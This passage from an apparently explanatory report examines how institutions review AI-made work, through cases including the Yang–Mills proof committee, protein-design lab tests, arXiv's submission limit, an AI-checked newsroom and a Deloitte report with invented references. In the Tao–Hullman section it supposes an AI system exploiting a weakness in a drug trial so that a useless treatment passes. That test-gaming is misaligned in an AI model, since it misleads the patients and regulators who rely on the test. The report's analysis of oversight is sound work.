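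People could prepare for the exam and pass without having done the work. One participant prepared for five minutes for the unfamiliar paper, in a related field, and scored 50.6, compared with 53.1 on their own paper. Another used an AI model to go through the unfamiliar paper beforehand and scored only 1.3. Someone with a career at stake could study for weeks. Payan and colleagues might not see this as a failure, because the exam is meant to measure whether people know enough to check the work. It doesn't show that they checked it or that the work is right.

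The authority could use the same idea informally. Before accepting the review, it could ask the analyst who signed it why the table leaves out four of the trials the system opened. An analyst who can't answer probably hasn't checked that part.

### The costs of keeping and reading records

An audit trail can be much longer than the work it describes, and a research agent may write tens of thousands of lines of code. The authority can read a random sample of the entries, but may miss a single crucial step. It can also have a model read everything, but then it needs a reason to trust the model. If each claim links clearly to its evidence, both people and models have less to read.

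Records can also expose confidential information, such as patient data or unpublished results. *Agent Flight Recorder* (2026) describes a system that encrypts each entry and lets its owner disclose entries one at a time. An auditor can then confirm that nobody has changed the disclosed entries, but the owner may withhold important ones. The system also doesn't guarantee that it records every event. Zhao and colleagues recommend limiting the independent record to the details needed to check the claim.

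A review can reach a wrong conclusion even if its trail is complete and accurate. Suppose the AI system searched the right databases, read every paper and calculated the average correctly, and a knowledgeable analyst approved the result. If researchers had published only the trials in which exercise classes worked, the review would still overstate the benefit, and its trail would contain no sign of a mistake. If someone later found the missing trials, the trail would still show which parts of the review needed to change.

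## Cases of AI-made work reviewed by institutions

Institutions have already had to decide, outside controlled experiments, whether to accept AI-made work. These cases show how a review works, what resources it takes and how reviewers can miss an error. They can't show how often reviewers miss errors, because the only known errors are those that somebody found and reported. For example, Xena notes that a sign error led to the retraction of three of the 722 mathematics papers that OpenAI released in October 2026. That is 0.4% of the papers, but the true error rate could be much higher if few people have read the others closely.

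### The Yang–Mills committee

In 1954, the physicists Chen Ning Yang and Robert Mills wrote down a type of theory that now describes every fundamental force except gravity. *Yang-Mills Exists* (4gravitons, 2026), a post on a physics blog, explains that physicists use the theory through well-tested approximations, but nobody had proved that an exact version exists. In late October 2026, OpenAI announced an AI-made proof that one does for "pure" Yang–Mills theory, which leaves out matter. Proving this is the first step of a Millennium Prize problem, one of seven math problems that each carried a million-dollar reward.

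OpenAI approached David Gross rather than posting the proof. Gross, who won a Nobel Prize for a discovery about Yang–Mills theory, formed a committee of himself and four others. Arthur Jaffe is a major figure in making such theories mathematically consistent, and Michael Douglas has followed progress on this problem for twenty years. The other two, Igor Klebanov and Nikita Nekrasov, are mathematically skilled physicists.

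OpenAI had supplied a version of the proof in Lean, so a computer could check it. The version for human readers was 1,147 pages long, according to *Sous pression des mathématiciens, les physiciens chargés de vérifier la preuve secrète* (Lausson, 2026). The committee had to judge whether the Lean theorem was the one OpenAI had announced. On 3 November, Douglas and colleagues were still comparing the Lean theorem's definitions with the standard ones in physics and mathematics.

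In their 25 November statement in *Proof by OpenAI of the existence of Quantum Yang-Mills Theory*, Douglas, Gross and colleagues (2026) called the original formal theorem "a bit too weak" to show that the theory was Yang–Mills theory. In a simpler case, a theorem might establish only that some theory satisfies the usual axioms for a quantum theory of fields. Physicists have long been able to construct theories of particles that never interact, and these satisfy the axioms, so the theorem would be true without proving anything about Yang–Mills.

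The committee wrote stronger tests and the proof passed them, so OpenAI's claim was right, though its own test hadn't established it. One of the papers OpenAI released in October has a similar mismatch. The paper claims to prove Lech's multiplicity conjecture, an algebra problem open since 1960, but Xena found that the main theorem in the accompanying Lean code is only a corollary from the paper.

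The committee also found that OpenAI had not properly credited the earlier work that the construction relies on. A proof checker can't detect this, because a proof's validity doesn't depend on who came up with its ideas. Judging credit requires people who know the earlier work. In a small field, those people have often contributed to that work, so they may have a stake in the verdict.

The review took about a month and covered only OpenAI's first submission. The *Statement by the Yang-Mills Working Group* from KITP, the physics institute where Gross works, describes a wider project that also includes the theory of the strong nuclear force. On 25 November the committee released the remaining material, marked as unassessed, with a list of the problems it knew about.

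By then many people were annoyed that the committee had kept the proof to itself. Its members replied that the weak theorem and the missing credits showed the value of a short, fixed delay, because readers could then get the proof with an explanation of what it establishes. But nobody else could check the proof during the delay, including two mathematicians who had posted their own unfinished work on the problem. The committee conceded that the group that applies a policy on delays shouldn't also set it, and promised to release later material without delay.

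4gravitons suggests that OpenAI approached Gross to win the approval of a leading figure in the field. If so, the finding on credit is some evidence that the committee judged independently.

Publishing a proof immediately doesn't settle questions of credit either. In September 2026, OpenAI announced that its AI had solved another Millennium Prize problem, on the Navier–Stokes equations for fluid flow. The Next Web's *OpenAI publishes its Navier-Stokes proof* reports that the company then posted a paper and a Lean version, which anyone can rerun. Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026) describes questions about outside mathematicians' unpublished research, which rerunning the proof can't resolve. Dated drafts and records of what the model had seen would be more useful for answering them.

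Without a formal proof, experts have to check the argument too. In February 2026, OpenAI published attempts at all ten problems in First Proof, a challenge set by mathematicians. After expert feedback, the company said that at least five were probably correct, but it no longer stood by one it had been confident about, according to dig.watch's *OpenAI model revises proof claim*.

Even a formal proof can be hard for an outsider to check. When Anthropic asked Xena's author to look at its 13-million-line Lean proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, the author's computer ran out of memory. The author could compile the code only after Anthropic provided access to a 96-core machine. A sceptic would want someone to repeat the check on a machine that Anthropic had not supplied.

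### Protein designs and the laboratory

OpenAI's protein designs needed laboratory testing because no committee could have determined whether they worked. In *GPT-6 models demonstrate intrinsic protein-design capabilities*, published on 24 November 2026, OpenAI reported that its general-purpose models could design new proteins to bind (attach to) chosen target molecules. In laboratory tests, proteins based on GPT-6.2's designs showed evidence of binding across five targets. About 11% of the designs bound their targets, according to UA.News's summary of a report in *Nature*.

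A program can check that a design is a valid protein sequence and predict its shape, but only a laboratory test can confirm that the protein binds to its target. The laboratory has to make the protein and measure the binding, which usually takes weeks. The result doesn't depend on how confidently the design was explained, and the person running the test doesn't need to understand why it should work.

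The test can still give wrong results. Some proteins stick to almost anything, so the laboratory also has to try them on unrelated molecules. A good design can fail because the cells used to produce the protein make too little of it.

If every design had an independent 11% chance of success, a laboratory would have to test 26 designs to have a 95% chance of finding at least one that binds. But success rates can differ widely between targets. Suppose the laboratory tested equal numbers of designs for five targets, and 51% worked for one target but only 1% for each of the others. The average would still be 11%, but a laboratory working on one of the harder targets would need to test about 300 designs for the same 95% chance.

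Binding is only the first requirement for a medicine. A protein may bind without changing what the target does, or it may harm the patient, and tests for these problems take much longer. Specialised biology models helped supply the sequences and choose which candidates to test, so GPT-6.2 deserves only part of the credit for the result. A laboratory could measure how much the selection helped by also testing a random sample of the designs it would otherwise discard.

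An 11% success rate can be good enough because a laboratory can discard the failures. The health authority can't fund 26 recommended programmes and keep the one that works. Even one programme would take years to assess.

A developer can also use laboratory results as known answers to test a model judge's predictions and learn how far to trust the judge on the next batch of similar proteins.

### arXiv's limit on submissions

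Researchers use the website arXiv to share papers, often before peer review. On 1 October 2026, arXiv limited each submitter to two papers a month. Its announcement, *Fair Moderation, Equitable Access, and AI*, called this a stopgap in response to AI. Monthly submissions had roughly doubled in two years, to 40,363 in September, and moderators were seeing more "thin papers of narrow scope". Submissions in theoretical high-energy physics rose by about 30% in a year, after growing by no more than 8% in any of the previous 20 years, according to *数学刚被AI“攻陷”，物理学家会是下一批吗？* (2026), an article on the Chinese news site Huxiu.

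Software can count a person's submissions and check file formats. Moderators decide whether a paper belongs on the site, typically within a few days, but they don't judge whether its findings are right. At five minutes a paper, moderating 40,000 papers would take more than 3,300 hours, about what 20 full-time staff work in a month.

Submissions kept rising after the limit took effect, reaching 42,152 in October, a record at the time, as Times Higher Education reported in *Submissions to preprint server keep rising despite author cap*. They might have risen further without the limit, but it affects only people who would have submitted three or more papers. Suppose 35,000 people submit one paper each and 1,000 people submit five each, or 40,000 papers in total. The limit would remove 3,000 papers, and 9% more one-paper submitters would be enough to replace them.

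The limit saves moderators time, but it also treats a careful third paper the same as a worthless one. In *Verification Is Not Knowledge* (2026), the computer scientist Jessica Hullman describes her proposal for a different way to ration attention in peer review. Reviewers would save their expert judgement for papers that a detector has not flagged as heavily AI-written.

Such proposals arise partly because some authors seem unlikely to understand the claims they submit. But the amount of AI-written text is only a rough guide to understanding. A researcher who used AI only to improve their English might be able to defend every result, while someone who rewrote an AI system's paper by hand might not. An exam such as greCAPTCHA would test understanding more directly, but it would take everyone more time. Hullman's rule could also leave a correct and important AI-written result without an expert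 reader.

### A newsroom that checks everything

VG, Norway's largest newspaper, publishes about 200 articles a day, and an AI model proposes the headline, search terms and similar details for each one. A second model screens each suggestion before a journalist sees it. The journalist then checks it, and in some newsrooms an editor does too (Trattner, 2026, *I have a front-row seat to Norway’s cutting-edge AI newsroom experiment*). Trattner directs a research centre that VG's owner helps to fund.

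Nobody had measured how long the checks take or how many errors they miss. In October 2026, the second model rejected about one in six of the first model's attempts across all the newsrooms that use the system, which is the closest figure to an error rate. That figure includes both models' mistakes, so very different combinations of mistakes could produce it.

| If the second model rejects | Bad suggestions before screening | Bad suggestions among those it accepts |
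|---|---|---|
| All bad suggestions and 5% of good ones | 12% | 0% |
| 80% of bad suggestions and 10% of good ones | 10% | 2% |
| Half of bad suggestions and no good ones | 33% | 20% |

In the first row, the journalists have no errors left to catch, while in the last, one in five suggestions contains an error they must catch. The newsrooms could find out which row is closest to the truth by having an editor carefully check a random sample of the suggestions that the second model accepts.

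Trattner obtained more detail from *Bergens Tidende*, a regional newspaper with the same owner. Its reporters publish 15 to 20 stories of their own a day, and AI writes a short version of each finished story. The newspaper's development editor, Jan Stian Vold, estimates that a reporter takes between a few seconds and a couple of minutes to check the short version, and an editor takes another minute or two. Together, the checks take about one to four minutes, compared with three to five minutes to write the short version by hand. Using AI therefore usually saves time, but the saving could disappear if a handwritten version would not have needed an editor.

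Vold guesses that one short version in ten needs a correction, usually for clumsy grammar or a missing point, and "almost never" for invented facts. As far as the newspaper knows, it has never published a critical mistake this way. Johanna Johansson, who works on AI for the newspaper's owner, told Trattner that invented facts are "surprisingly common" in AI-generated content in general, but Vold's guess covers only summaries of stories that the reporters had just written.

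Checking seems to take much longer when the checker doesn't know the material. Trattner cites a survey of 1,150 American employees, who said they spent nearly two hours dealing with each piece of AI-generated work that only looked finished. The comparison with a newspaper summary is rough, because these documents were longer and the times are self-reported. Trattner attributes the difference to the fact that the reporter already knows what a right answer would look like, while an office worker often has to find out. The health authority's staff are in the office worker's position, because they haven't read the trials.

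Reporters and editors can miss errors even when they check every summary, especially when nine in ten are fine and the reporter is in a hurry. At 15 to 20 stories a day, with one summary in ten faulty, about 550 to 730 summaries a year contain faults. If reporters and editors together missed 5% of these, the newspaper would publish around 30 faulty summaries a year, most with small faults. It could measure the actual miss rate by planting errors in some summaries, then removing any that reviewers missed before the stories are published.

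### A consultancy report with invented references

In July 2025, Australia's employment department published a 237-page report that it had commissioned from the consultancy Deloitte for 440,000 Australian dollars. The report examined a computer system that automates penalties for welfare recipients. That October, the Associated Press reported that it cited academic works that did not exist and attributed words to a federal judge that the judge had never written.

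A program could have caught both kinds of error by looking up each reference and searching the court's judgment for the quotation. Deloitte or the department could have run these checks before publication. Chris Rudge, a researcher in health and welfare law at the University of Sydney, found up to 20 errors in the published report. He noticed that it credited a colleague with a book outside her field that he had never heard of. Like the Norwegian reporters, he recognised a mistake quickly because he already knew the material.

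The department published a corrected version about three months after the original. It disclosed that Deloitte had used an AI system, and Deloitte agreed to repay part of its fee. The department said the substance of the report and its recommendations had not changed.

A recommendation that stays the same after a source is removed is less reassuring than it sounds. Either other evidence supports it or the source never played a part in it, and replacing an invented paper with a real one wouldn't show which. A reader would need to know what evidence the consultants had when they reached their conclusions, and a corrected reference list doesn't record that.

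### Whether correct output is enough

In a talk in October 2026, the mathematician Terence Tao asked how comfortable people would be taking a cancer treatment produced by AI. In his example, the treatment has a formal certificate of correctness and has passed a phase 3 trial, the large trial in patients that usually comes before approval, but no human understands how the AI found it. According to Hullman, critics replied that a patient with advanced cancer would of course welcome the treatment.

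Medical practice partly supports the critics. Doctors gave patients aspirin for about 70 years before anyone explained how it works. A trial can show that a treatment helps without showing why, and patients would die if doctors withheld effective drugs until someone could explain them.

Hullman answers that Tao's example depends on what happens if the trial is wrong. An AI system might have exploited a weakness in the trial, such as a follow-up period too short for the harm to appear. Aspirin's makers weren't searching through thousands of drugs for one that would pass a particular test. Even without such a weakness, testing many candidates produces false successes. If 200 useless drugs each had a one-in-40 chance of passing a trial, about five would pass. People who understood a drug would have other reasons to trust or doubt it, and a better idea of what to investigate if patients fell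 ill.

Hullman therefore puts more weight on *accountability* than on understanding as a private state of mind. She means that somebody can explain what supports a claim and respond when others challenge it. If researchers can't explain the claims in their own paper, there is nobody to consult when those claims fail. She also argues that mathematics has distorted the debate, because a computer can confirm that a proof is correct without anyone understanding it, and few other fields separate correctness from understanding so clearly.

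Human understanding doesn't guarantee correct answers either. For a benchmark called TheoPhysEval, physicists contributed 50 research problems they had solved but never published. GPT-6 Astra's answers matched theirs on nearly 90% of the problems (Kagan-Kans, 2026, *I spoke to seven physics experts grappling with the AI revolution*). When the researchers showed the model the physicists' solutions and asked where it had gone wrong, it argued that the physicists had made the mistakes. The physicists rechecked their work, and Astra's score rose to 49 out of 50. One of them, Andreas Karch, now has the model check one of his old papers for errors each day.

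This supports the critics, since the model found errors that experts had missed in their own work. However, confirming that the model was right required people who understood the calculations. The comparison also couldn't reveal a mistake that both Astra and the physicists had made.

Some objections to AI-made research would remain even if every result were correct, because they concern how people do research and who decides what it is for. In its *AHM Statement on OpenAI’s October 6 Release of Mathematical Documents* (2026), a guest post on Tao's blog, the Association for Human Mathematics complains that "Mathematicians did not ask for this work to be done". An advisory group on mathematics and AI had said that companies should not test advanced mathematical problems on their internal models. The association argues that the norms of research keep mathematics trustworthy and in the public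 interest. Georgescu (2026), in *The Invariants of Physics Research*, similarly argues that the pursuit of understanding matters as much as its results and depends on experience, community and time.

The health authority has a more practical reason to want someone who understands the falls review. A clinic might ask why the authority is paying for group classes instead of exercises at home, or whether the results apply to people with dementia, and the review may not cover either question. An analyst who had only confirmed that the table was correct would have to commission another review, but one who understands the trials could say which of them help answer the question and how much.
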